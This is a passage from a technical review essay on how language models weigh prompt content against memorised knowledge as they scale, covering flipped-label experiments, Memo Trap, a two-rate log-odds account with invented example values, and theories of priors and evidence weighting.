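Whether the rise in memorised answers with model size is an improvement depends on what the prompt is for. Longpre and colleagues treat the substituted answer as correct and the memorised one as a failure to read, which suits a system that answers from up-to-date documents. Fouilhé and colleagues want a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final to accept a prompt saying that Spain beat Argentina, but they also want models to resist false information that an attacker has planted, where relying on memorised answers helps. Nguyen and colleagues note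 that the right behaviour can depend on the task, since a summary of a news article should stick to the article, while a critique of its objectivity may need outside knowledge.

The Poland prompt leaves unclear whether to answer from the passage or from pretraining knowledge. Pretraining gives almost no support to the idea that London is the capital of Poland, but it presumably includes many exercises in which the right answer is whatever the passage just stated. The model's prior that the prompt is a reading exercise can therefore be much higher than its prior that London is Poland's capital. A model that writes "London" may only have inferred that it is completing such an exercise, so its answer is poor evidence that one sentence overcame a strong prior about Poland.

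In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) removed this ambiguity by telling models which source to use. They built a separate test for each model from claims the model already treated as true, then added passages that agreed with those claims, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. One absurd passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. In both cases, the source it was told not to use still influenced its answers. Contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

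Sun and colleagues found that both drops were larger in GPT-5.2 than in the open models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-5.2 differs from those models in much more than size and each model faced its own set of questions. But the result is evidence against the idea that a more capable model will automatically choose the appropriate source.

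Instructions mattered even more in Jeripity Venkata (2026), *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, which tested five recent models on questions about films, books and people. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed a false statement in three situations: when it came before the question, when the model had already answered in an earlier turn, and when the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions.

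| Model | Statement alone | After the model has answered | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Many of the answers in the table don't involve a real conflict, because the models knew only 40% to 62% of the facts without help. But ignorance can't explain all of the answers, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still accepted the bare false statement 99% of the time on the best-known third of the questions. When these two models had already given an answer, they accepted the false statement on about 95% of the obscure questions and 71% or 72% of the best-known ones.

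Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they gave models evidence of different quality. Swapping one name in a real passage leaves details that still fit the original answer, while a passage written around the false answer is consistent throughout. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of passage, but Fouilhé and colleagues found that supporting text had an effect in all 31 models they tested, which is consistent with this explanation. In the T5 experiments, implausible substitutions similarly led the model to keep the original answer. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, it did so at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

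The same conflict can affect scoring when a language model grades the answers. Sun and colleagues found that, on 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the human graders agreed with each other. For a question about treating toothache at home, the expected answer was "yes", and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

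## How can both trends hold at once?

A larger model may have a stronger pretrained prior and also update more on each piece of evidence in its prompt. If these two effects grow at different rates with model size, larger models could follow short prompts less than smaller models do, and long prompts more. This explanation combines published formulas and is not the finding of any one study. It takes the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to individual models and lets its constants vary with model size.

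### The account and its threshold

For a model of size S, the log-odds of following the context after N examples are

log-odds = b(S) + γ(S) × g(N), with g(N) = N^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds, γ is the evidence weight and α is the discount on later examples, which for now is the same at every size. Differentiating with respect to size gives

change in log-odds with size = b′(S) + γ′(S) × g(N)

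where b′ and γ′ are the rates at which b and γ change as models grow. The account assumes that b′ is negative, because the prior turns further against the context, and that γ′ is positive. Larger models then follow the context less when g(N) is below −b′/γ′ and more when it is above. This threshold depends on how fast the prior strengthens relative to the evidence weight, not on how strong the prior already is.

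To compare two particular models, we can use the differences between their b and γ values instead of rates of change. Suppose α is zero, so that g(N) = N, and suppose a small model has b = −2 and γ = 0.05, while a large one has b = −5 and γ = 0.5 (all invented values). The large model's b is lower by 3 and its γ is higher by 0.45, so the two curves cross at 3/0.45, or about 6.7 examples. The table gives each model's probability of following the context.

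| Examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 32 | 40% | over 99.9% |

A researcher would find that the larger model relies more on its prior than the smaller one when given two examples, but less when given 32. Both models still give the memorised answer about 84% of the time where their curves cross, so this crossing is different from the crossover point N*, where a single model has even odds of giving the memorised answer. N* is 10 examples for the larger model and 40 for the smaller one.

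If α also changes with size, at a rate α′, the derivative gains a term:

change in log-odds with size = b′ + γ′ × N^(1−α) − γ × α′ × N^(1−α) × ln N

With one example, ln N is zero and the extra term vanishes, so α cannot explain any difference between model sizes. On longer prompts, the term makes total evidence grow faster with size if later examples lose less value in larger models (α′ < 0). If α rises with size instead, total evidence stops growing with size once ln N exceeds γ′/(γα′). Larger models could then follow the context less than smaller ones on very short and very long prompts, and more on prompts in between.

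### How a U shape can arise

With three model sizes, the same formula can produce inverse scaling, U-shaped scaling or steady improvement, depending only on prompt length. The values are again invented, and α is zero.

| Model | b | γ | 0 examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 | 0.05 | 27% | 31% | 45% |
| Medium | −3 | 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| Large | −4 | 1.5 | 2% | 88% | over 99.9% |

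The U shape appears at four examples because the prior strengthens mostly between the small and medium models, while the evidence weight increases mostly between the medium and large ones. Four lies between the thresholds for the two steps up in size, which are about 13 examples for the first and 0.8 for the second. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models perform a distractor task that the largest can ignore. The two-rate account is compatible with that but doesn't require the largest model to have any new ability. If the evidence weight grew early and the prior late, the result could be an inverted U.

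Pythia's answers about capitals roughly follow the U shape. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the models favoured the false capital less often as size increased up to 2.8 billion parameters, then more often again at the two largest sizes.

### One instruction, one sentence or 32 examples

The account explains all three kinds of conflict experiment in the same way. An instruction about a proverb and a false sentence about a capital both provide little evidence, so a larger model's stronger prior determines the result. Thirty-two flipped examples provide enough evidence for the larger model's higher γ to outweigh its prior.

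An instruction, a sentence and a labelled review can't be counted as equal amounts of evidence, and the priors they contradict also differ. Large models might do well with flipped labels because the prompt contains 32 examples, or because the association between "positive" and praise strengthens more slowly with model size than memorization of a proverb does. Only experiments that vary the amount of evidence within one task can distinguish these explanations.

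In Krishna Kumar's film-review figures, Gemma 12B was more accurate by the true labels than Gemma 1B after one flipped example, almost level with it after four, and less accurate after eight. This reversal matches the invented example, but Gemma 4B doesn't fit the pattern, since it stayed well above both after eight flipped examples. The 12B model's early lead may also come from greater skill at judging reviews rather than from resisting evidence.

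Gao and Gao's measurements of Qwen3 provide more direct support, because the influence of the examples grew faster with model size than the influence of the label words.

### What one added example did

Wei and colleagues' experiment with one added example comes closer to a test, because it measures accuracy at each model size with two amounts of evidence. The table gives those accuracies as log-odds for the three PaLM models that were trained on the same data. The gain is the change in log-odds from adding the example.

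| Task | Measure | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | original prompt | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| | gain from one example | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Memo Trap | original prompt | −0.69 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| | gain from one example | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Resisting Correction | original prompt | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| | gain from one example | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.55 |

Redefine fits the account very well. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, the log-odds on the original prompt fell by 0.84, while the gain from an example rose by 0.88. That puts the threshold at just under one example, which is why accuracy with one example was almost flat across model sizes. The account then implies that with two examples, accuracy on Redefine should rise with size, at least in PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues' results with Gopher give reason to doubt this, because accuracy kept falling with size even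 when they added examples.

The other two tasks support only the claim that γ rises with model size. The gain from an example grew with size on both, but the log-odds on the original prompt rose steadily on Resisting Correction and barely dipped before rising on Memo Trap. The evidence that γ rises is therefore stronger than the evidence that b falls. The original prompts also contain an instruction, so their log-odds already combine the prior with some evidence. Measuring b alone would require a version of each prompt without the instruction.

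The choice of example also matters. When Wei and colleagues used the same handwritten example throughout, the gain still rose with model size on Redefine and Resisting Correction, but on Memo Trap it fell from 1.63 at 62 billion parameters to 1.06 at 540 billion. On Modus Tollens, a logic task from the same contest, adding a randomly chosen solved example even lowered accuracy, from 57.7% to 12.6% for the 62B model and from 76.0% to 50.5% for the 540B model.

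All these conversions treat accuracy as though it were the model's probability on a typical question. If a model is nearly certain about each question, its gain partly reflects how many questions it happened to be close to answering differently.

### What a repeated sentence did in Pythia

The two trends that Du and colleagues found in Pythia, for relevant text and for familiar entities, fit the account but do not measure b or γ directly. They also found that on yes-or-no questions, assertive statements ("Definitely, the capital of …") generally had more effect than plain ones, and that this advantage was greatest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They suggest that smaller models are worse at using the context and that larger ones have stronger priors. In the formula, this would mean that the evidence weight grows early and the prior grows late, which is the opposite order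 from the U-shape example.

Fouilhé and colleagues' repeated-sentence test roughly measures how far extra text moves each model. A second copy of the false statement left every Pythia model between 85% and 97%, so it must have raised the log-odds by at least 1.5 in each of the four models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, and by at most 0.3 in the smallest. Four or eight copies made little further difference.

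The larger models responded much more to the repetition, and the decline with size nearly disappeared. But the second copy adds no information, so the gain may reflect how sensitive larger Pythia models are to repetition more than how well they use evidence.

### When the prompt favours the memorised answer

Memo Trap prompts contain evidence for both answers, which breaks the assumption so far that everything in the prompt supports the context-supported answer. Before the model reads "Absence makes the heart grow", the proverb is very unlikely, because very little text quotes it. Those five words are part of the prompt and make the proverb likely, so they are evidence for "fonder", just as the instruction is evidence for "heavy".

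Let e₁ be the evidence from the instruction and e₂ the evidence from the opening words. The log-odds of writing "heavy" are then

log-odds = b + γ × (e₁ − e₂)

where b now refers to the moment before the opening words. Suppose that b is zero, the instruction is worth 2 units and the opening words are worth 3. A model with γ = 0.5 has log-odds of −0.5 and follows the instruction 38% of the time. A model with γ = 2 has log-odds of −2 and follows it 12% of the time. The second model does worse only because it makes better use of its prompt, and its prior is no stronger.

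Pretraining still matters in this version, but it enters through the likelihoods, because a model must have learned the proverb to assign those five words a high probability as its opening. Whether to call the failure a "strong prior" therefore depends partly on how we classify the opening words. Their effect belongs to b if they are part of the question and to the other term if they are evidence. An experimenter could estimate this effect by quoting two, three or five words of each proverb and checking whether every extra word hurts the performance of larger models more.

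Wei and colleagues' list of distractor tasks suggests that this problem is common. In at least four of the contest's eleven tasks, the distractor draws on something in the prompt, such as an injected command or the answer to the previous example. In one of them, Pattern Matching Suppression, a model must give an unpredictable ending to a series of two alternating symbols. The PaLM models with 8 billion parameters or more chose the right ending at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the 1B model. The pattern they continued was in the prompt, so they didn't need to have memorised it.

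The text around a false fact can have a similar effect. Besides trying "Of course", Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals between the false sentence and the question. This lowered the share of prompts on which the false capital was more probable in six of the seven Pythia models, including from 51% to 31% in the 12-billion-parameter model. In all seven models, the share was higher with the same amount of text about plant cells than with the true statements.

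The inserted statements never mentioned either of the two competing capitals. A run of correct capitals may therefore have served as evidence that the text was accurate about capitals. But the share also fell from 96% to 70% in the smallest model, which recalls few facts of any kind, so at least some of the effect could come from similar sentences interfering with copying.

### Examples are not equal units of evidence

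The N in the formula should count only examples on which the two hypotheses disagree. The error-free demonstrations in the original prompt of Resisting Correction supply almost no evidence for copying over correcting, because both give the same output when there is no error to fix.

Bayes' rule requires this correction, but the correction also makes the account harder to test. Anyone can explain away a failed prediction by calling the examples uninformative, unless the researcher decides which examples count as informative before seeing the results.

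Models can give different weights to evidence that contains the same information. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters the results of coin tosses. Some prompts listed 64 tosses in order, and others gave only the total numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would draw the same conclusion from both. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and compared how strongly each model's estimate depended on the old tosses and on the new ones. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth, which should ideally be 64.

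The table gives this number for four of the models. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and the other for the probability of heads on the next toss.

| Model | List, next hundred | Totals, next hundred | List, next toss | Totals, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
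| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the list carried as much weight as 20 to 53 observations, and the totals as much as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Which format carried more weight depended on the model and the question, so a constant correction would not remove the difference. The account therefore needs at least a separate γ for each format, not just one for each model size.

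γ could still rise with size despite these results. Li and colleagues' measure is a ratio of old evidence to new, so a model that responded twice as strongly to both would get the same number. Another of their measurements suggests an increase. When models with 8 to 12 billion parameters were asked about the next hundred tosses, their estimates hardly followed a list of 64 tosses. Their slopes were 0.02 to 0.32, where 1 means following the list fully. The slope was 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B, but these two models also differ from some of the smaller ones in family or generation.

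*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a similar trend in five model families. Updates made by models with more parameters correlated more strongly with the updates that Bayes' theorem prescribes. But a correlation also ignores overall scale, so a model's score would stay the same if it doubled every update. The result suggests that larger models are better at telling strong evidence from weak, but it cannot show that a given piece of evidence changes their beliefs more.

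### An experiment that could refute the account

If b and γ can take any value at each size, the account can fit almost anything. With one prompt length per size, a suitable b reproduces every result, whatever γ is. With two lengths and a fixed α, b and γ can be chosen to match the data exactly. Wei and colleagues' experiment has two amounts of evidence per size, so the formula fits their results exactly, and only the signs of the changes in b and γ could contradict the account. Testing the curve requires at least three lengths per size if α is fixed in advance and four if it isn't. The version that Kowalyshyn and colleagues use also has a floor and a ceiling, which would raise the minimum from four to six if these had to be fitted too.

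The account makes one prediction that does not depend on the particular values, which is that once a larger model has overtaken a smaller one, it should stay ahead however many examples follow. This assumes that α is the same at every size. Each model's log-odds then form a straight line when plotted against g(N), and two straight lines cross at most once.

To test this, a researcher could take a series of base models with shared training data, such as Pythia, and one task in which the prompt conflicts with the prior. All the examples would use the same format, and each would have to distinguish between the two hypotheses. The researcher would record the models' probabilities with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to perhaps 128 examples, fit the curves to the results at half of these lengths, and predict how the model sizes would rank at the other half. A parallel task with no memorised answer would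 show whether γ rises even when there is no reason to expect the prior to change.

It is essential to take a reading before giving the model any evidence, because otherwise b is estimated only from the fit. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* has a suitable design, with one reading before any evidence and another at every number of findings up to 16, but it did not compare different sizes of the same model.

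Several outcomes would count against the account:

- Larger models follow short prompts less, but their log-odds at zero examples are no lower.
- Larger models follow long prompts more, but their evidence weight is no higher.
- The order of the sizes reverses far from the predicted threshold, or reverses twice although α is the same.

There appears to be no published fit of b and γ across several sizes of a pretrained language model. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers and left larger models to future work. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted separate constants for the ring and the grid in one 8-billion-parameter model. They propose testing larger Llama models to see whether the prior against complex arrangements grows with capacity.

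The closest experiment is by Arora and colleagues, who trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial dataset with five hidden processes. The models had up to 114 million parameters and roughly equal training compute. The efficiency coefficient K rose with the length of the examples, particularly in larger models, which gives some support to the idea that the evidence weight grows with size. The fitted priors were noisy but about equal for the five processes, which were equally common in the training data. Given that equal frequency, though, b wouldn't be expected to become more negative as the models grew.

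Arora and colleagues also fitted their formula to seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 16% of the mean probability, and a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation fit slightly better, so a good fit alone would be weak support for the account. A stronger test would use a version of GINC in which one process is far more common than the others. The experimenter would then know the true prior. They could prompt models of every size with examples of a rare process to see whether the larger ones predict it worse at first but need fewer examples to catch up.

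## Why would size change the prior and the use of evidence?

The two-rate account allows b and γ to change with model size but does not explain why either would. Several theories offer explanations, mostly based on networks simple enough to solve analytically or train many times.

### Larger models respond to more of each example

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Each example in a prompt is a list of numbers labelled with their weighted sum. The weights define the task. They are the same throughout a prompt but differ between prompts, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

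The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a particular combination of the numbers, such as their sum. Let λ₁ be the variance along the most variable direction, λ₂ the variance along the next, and so on. The network uses a matrix to relate the examples to the new input. Shi and colleagues measure size by the rank r of this matrix, which is the number of independent directions it can handle. They proved that, after pretraining on prompts with N examples, the best matrix of rank r gives direction i the weight

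vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + tr D) for i ≤ r, and vᵢ = 0 for i > r

where tr D is the sum of all the variances. A small network therefore treats the r most variable directions exactly as a large one does and ignores the rest. On average, the network's estimate of a task weight is λᵢvᵢ times the true value. With N = 100 and variances of 4, 1 and 0.2, these factors are 0.98, 0.94 and 0.79 in a network of rank 3, and 0.98, 0 and 0 in a network of rank 1.

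Covering more directions helps only if the labels depend on them. Suppose a test prompt has M examples, and their labels contain random errors with variance σ². If N is large, the expected squared error is approximately

U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M

where S is the part of the labels' variance that comes from the first r directions and U is the part that comes from the others. As r grows, U falls, but each added direction also brings its own estimation error. If the labels depend only on directions that a network of rank r already covers, a larger network of rank r′ has an additional error of about

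(r′ − r) × (S + σ²) / M

For example, if S is 1 and the prompt has 16 examples, the error of a rank-12 network is higher than that of a rank-4 network by 0.5 with perfect labels and by 1 when σ² is 1. The larger network does worse even with perfect labels because, in so few examples, irrelevant directions can seem to predict the label by chance. With 160 examples, both gaps would be a tenth as large.

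Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a nonlinear network that has to tell whether two hidden features of the input match. Here, size means the number of attention heads. Most pretraining tasks use a small set of important features. If tasks with other features are rare enough, the best small network covers only the important features, and its heads are a subset of the large network's. With two important features out of eight, the small network needs four heads and the large one needs eight. Irrelevant variation in the inputs then has half as much power in the small network as in the large one.

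This theory is about the use of evidence. It can't explain a stronger prior, because the task weights average zero in pretraining, so the linear network has no initial bias toward a rule or its reverse, and b is zero at every size.

### Reacting to noise and learning a flipped rule

Shi and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of the flipped-label results. But the label noise in their theorems is random and averages out to zero, whereas a prompt with every label flipped follows a consistent rule.

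Their formulas imply that neither network would show the size trend on a prompt with flipped labels. The linear network's output is proportional to the labels in its prompt, so reversing all the labels exactly reverses the output, at any rank. If it classified 80% of inputs correctly with ordinary labels, it would classify 20% correctly with flipped ones. The nonlinear network's output would not change, because its heads come in pairs with opposite weights, and the combined output of each pair stays the same when every label changes sign. In the language model experiments, by contrast, small models mostly kept using the ordinary labels, while some large ones switched to the flipped ones.

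The theory is more useful when only some labels are flipped. If a fraction p is flipped, the examples' average support for the ordinary labelling is multiplied by 1 − 2p, and the remaining variation acts as noise. Flipping a quarter of the labels removes half the support, and flipping half removes all of it. Up to that point, a larger model could lose more accuracy just by reacting to the noise.

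Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. These results replicate, in open models, the trend that Jerry Wei and colleagues found, but they do not show what causes the drop in accuracy.

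In another test, Shi and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence from a maths problem next to a film review. In the last layer, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both. This result fits the theory, but it covers only two models and one layer, and a model can attend to a sentence without changing its answer.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models favour words simply because those words appeared in the prompt. Among Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens, so larger models were not more distractible in general. Shi and colleagues' theory would predict the increase in copying. The resistance to false statements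 suggests a stronger prior, which their theory does not include.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning a rule from following an accidental pattern in tests of OLMo3, an open series with public training data and checkpoints. Some prompts contain arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer is 8. A model can do the sum or continue the count and answer 4. The 7-billion-parameter model tended strongly to continue such patterns, while the 32-billion-parameter model more often solved the problem. On film reviews with flipped labels, small models kept the ordinary labels, but large ones often adopted the flipped ones. The larger models in this series were therefore both readier to adopt flipped labels and better at ignoring accidental patterns, which is hard to explain if both behaviours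 come from sensitivity to noise.

Gao and Gao identify a possible physical basis for a higher γ. In the Qwen3 models, the group of components that carries the examples' influence grew with model size, and so did the net preference for flipped labels.

### Larger models memorise more of their training tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues offer a reason why the prior would change. In their urn experiment, the memorising predictor's prior covers only the urns in the training data, while the generalising predictor's covers every possible urn.

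Suppose the training data contain only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

| Balls drawn so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 82% | 67% |
| 3 red | 90% | 80% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 90% | 60% |

The memorising predictor learns faster when the balls come from a familiar urn. If they come from a new urn that is 60% red, it settles on 90%, and further draws do not correct it because it assigns the true urn a prior probability of zero.

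Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between these predictors. The log-odds that a network memorises are

c × T^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

where T is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted c, α and β to the networks' predictions. The formula has the same shape as the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to prompts, with training steps in place of examples. Early in training, the complexity term favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As training continues, the loss term grows, and the network may switch to memorising.

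Wurgaft and colleagues then varied the width of the networks' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. If the two complexities are 10,000 and 1,000 bits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty on memorising from 47 to 17. With α at 0.5, the network would then switch to memorising after about an eighth as much training. The falling β describes the effect of width but does not explain it, because the researchers fitted β to the networks rather than deriving it from their width.

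In the two-rate account, this theory mainly concerns b. A wider network concentrates its prior on the tasks it trained on, which makes b more negative for a task unlike any of them. That alone would make larger models worse at adopting flipped labels. But a memorising network also infers more from a few examples of a familiar task, so its evidence weight could be higher on those tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had earlier found a similar effect of capacity. They trained transformers to infer the weights in a noisy weighted sum of eight numbers, and varied the number of tasks, or sets of weights, in training. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks, while those trained on many came close to the best possible performance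 on new ones.

More data on the same tasks moved a network towards the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and towards the generalising predictor if it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a four-layer network half as wide. With 8,192 tasks, more data should therefore push the larger network towards memorising and the smaller one towards generalising.

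The effect of capacity may level off. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the large one wider did not. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, lowered the threshold.

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because the Bayesian prediction for their training data is the memorising one. To test whether these networks just had blurred memories of the training tasks, they blurred the memorising predictor by an optimal amount, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalising predictor is Bayesian too, with a broader prior. They also report that their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, which casts doubt on a sharp threshold. Both groups' results support the claim that extra capacity favours memorising, at least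 up to a point.

A network can also memorise only some of its training tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), this happened with more than about 256 tasks, and an extrapolation suggests that the network would memorise none if it were trained on more than about 5,000.

### What fits into a larger model

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for what a network of limited width learns from a mixture of regression tasks, each made up of features of varying importance. It defines a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's variance within that task. The best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Shi and colleagues derived a similar truncation, but theirs did not depend on task frequency.

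For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and the features of each have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. With room for a fifth, it would also learn the rare task's best feature.

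Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them, and these models also solved examples absent from training. Small models lost what they had learned about a rare task because updates from ordinary text overwrote it before the task appeared again.

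This could change b in either direction. An obscure capital or a little-known proverb is rare in training, so a larger model is more likely to have learned it and to resist a prompt that contradicts it. But text that uses labels in an unusual way is also rare, and a larger model is more likely to have learned that such tasks exist. Greater size could therefore make b more negative for a false capital and less negative for swapped labels. This would help explain why the two kinds of experiment give opposite trends, though Huang and colleagues did not test prompts that conflict with what a model has learned.

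Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, provide evidence from pretrained models that capacity favours memorising separate facts. They continued pretraining Pythia and OLMo 2 models on text that included facts about eight invented entities in nested categories. They then tested whether a model that had learned a property of one entity also assigned it to another entity in the same category. Models of every size trained on the same invented facts, and the larger ones generalised less. They also compared memorising speed in Pythia, and the larger models memorised the facts faster.

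Huang and colleagues had found that larger models generalise better on rare tasks. The amount of material may explain the difference, because each of their artificial tasks had about 5,000 training pairs, whereas eight entities with a few properties each are easy to memorise one by one.

### The training data limit the prior

A prior that perfectly matched the training data would equal the frequency of each task in those data. A larger model might get closer to that frequency but should not overshoot it. If ordinary labels were 10,000 times as common as swapped ones in comparable text, b should level off at about −9.2, however large the model becomes.

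Arora and colleagues fitted roughly equal priors to GINC's processes, which are equally common in the data, and this result is consistent with this expectation. Increasing a model's size does not automatically strengthen its prior for a task that the training data do not favor.

Size affected the use of examples in more than one way. The efficiency coefficient K rose with longer examples, particularly in the larger networks. Networks with one or two layers did not learn in context at all, although they made 80 and 40 passes through the training data, compared with 5 for the largest network. Yet the two-layer network's loss on new text was 1.348, close to the three-layer network's 1.341, so networks that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in how well they learn from examples.

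The original GINC experiments gave only weak evidence that size helps beyond lowering loss. They also trained models of every size for the same number of steps, which Arora and colleagues found leaves smaller ones undertrained.

The evidence a model can get from each example also has a limit, which it reaches when it assigns the example exactly the right probability under each task. Both b and γ should therefore change less and less with size as models approach a perfect fit to their training text.

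### Priors can weaken during training

Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, describes a prior that weakens as training continues. The tasks are again sets of weights, this time clustered around a common centre. Lee reduced a transformer to two adjustable numbers, so that its estimate of a task is proportional to

prior strength × centre of all tasks + in-context strength × task shown in the examples

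Both strengths grew at first, but later the in-context strength kept growing while the prior strength fell towards zero. Lee calls these changes in-context overfitting and prior forgetting. They did no harm when the examples and the final question came from the same task, as they always did in training. When the examples came from a different task, the error fell and then rose. An ordinary transformer showed the same U-shaped error.

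Lee varied training time, not model size. If larger models learn faster, they might end training further along this path, with weaker priors and a stronger response to examples. That would fit the flipped-label results but not Memo Trap, where Anthropic's large models got worse at following the instruction late in training. Wurgaft and colleagues also found the opposite, with their networks moving towards memorising.

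Differences in training data may explain the disagreement. Lee's network gets a new task in every prompt, so only the average task is worth learning, and the examples in the prompt are usually more informative than that average. Wurgaft and colleagues trained their networks on the same tasks repeatedly. Ordinary text includes both passages that recur word for word, such as proverbs, and passages that don't, such as most film reviews.

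Real training runs are also less smooth than these theories suggest. On the arithmetic problems with answers that count upwards, Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints reduced such swings but did not remove them.

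Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial methods of solving a problem compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one a model uses. Larger models were steadier on easy tasks but still swung between the two on harder ones. Wen and colleagues also found such swings on flipped labels, so a study that tests only one checkpoint of each model could mistake a temporary reversal for an effect of size.

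## What besides size shifts the balance?

Developers rarely release a small and a large model that differ only in size. The larger one has often trained on more text, and many released models have also had instruction tuning or further training on human preferences. If that training changes how a model weighs its prompt against what it learned in pretraining, researchers comparing released models can mistake its effect for an effect of size.

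Training can also hide a size trend. Fouilhé and colleagues found a correlation between size and memorised capitals of +0.90 in the base Qwen3 models but only +0.14 in the tuned ones. The tuned series includes an extra 32-billion-parameter model, so the two figures don't cover quite the same sizes. But tuning also lowered the share of memorised capitals by 26 points at 14 billion parameters and only 11 at 0.6 billion, which narrowed the gap between those two sizes by 15 points.

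### Tuning and the meaning of labels

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so the two series allow a comparison at each size. Lu and colleagues did not compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT in the same way because they could not tell whether the two shared the same base models.

With unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", tuning helped, especially in the smallest model. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, tuning made the models follow the examples less. PaLM followed the flipped labels often enough that its accuracy by the true labels fell well below chance, while Flan-PaLM's did not. Tuning resembled an increase in size on the first test and a decrease on the second. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens the ability to learn a pairing, but strengthens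 the influence of word meanings more. In the log-odds formula, γ rises, but b becomes so much more negative that the examples cannot make up for it.

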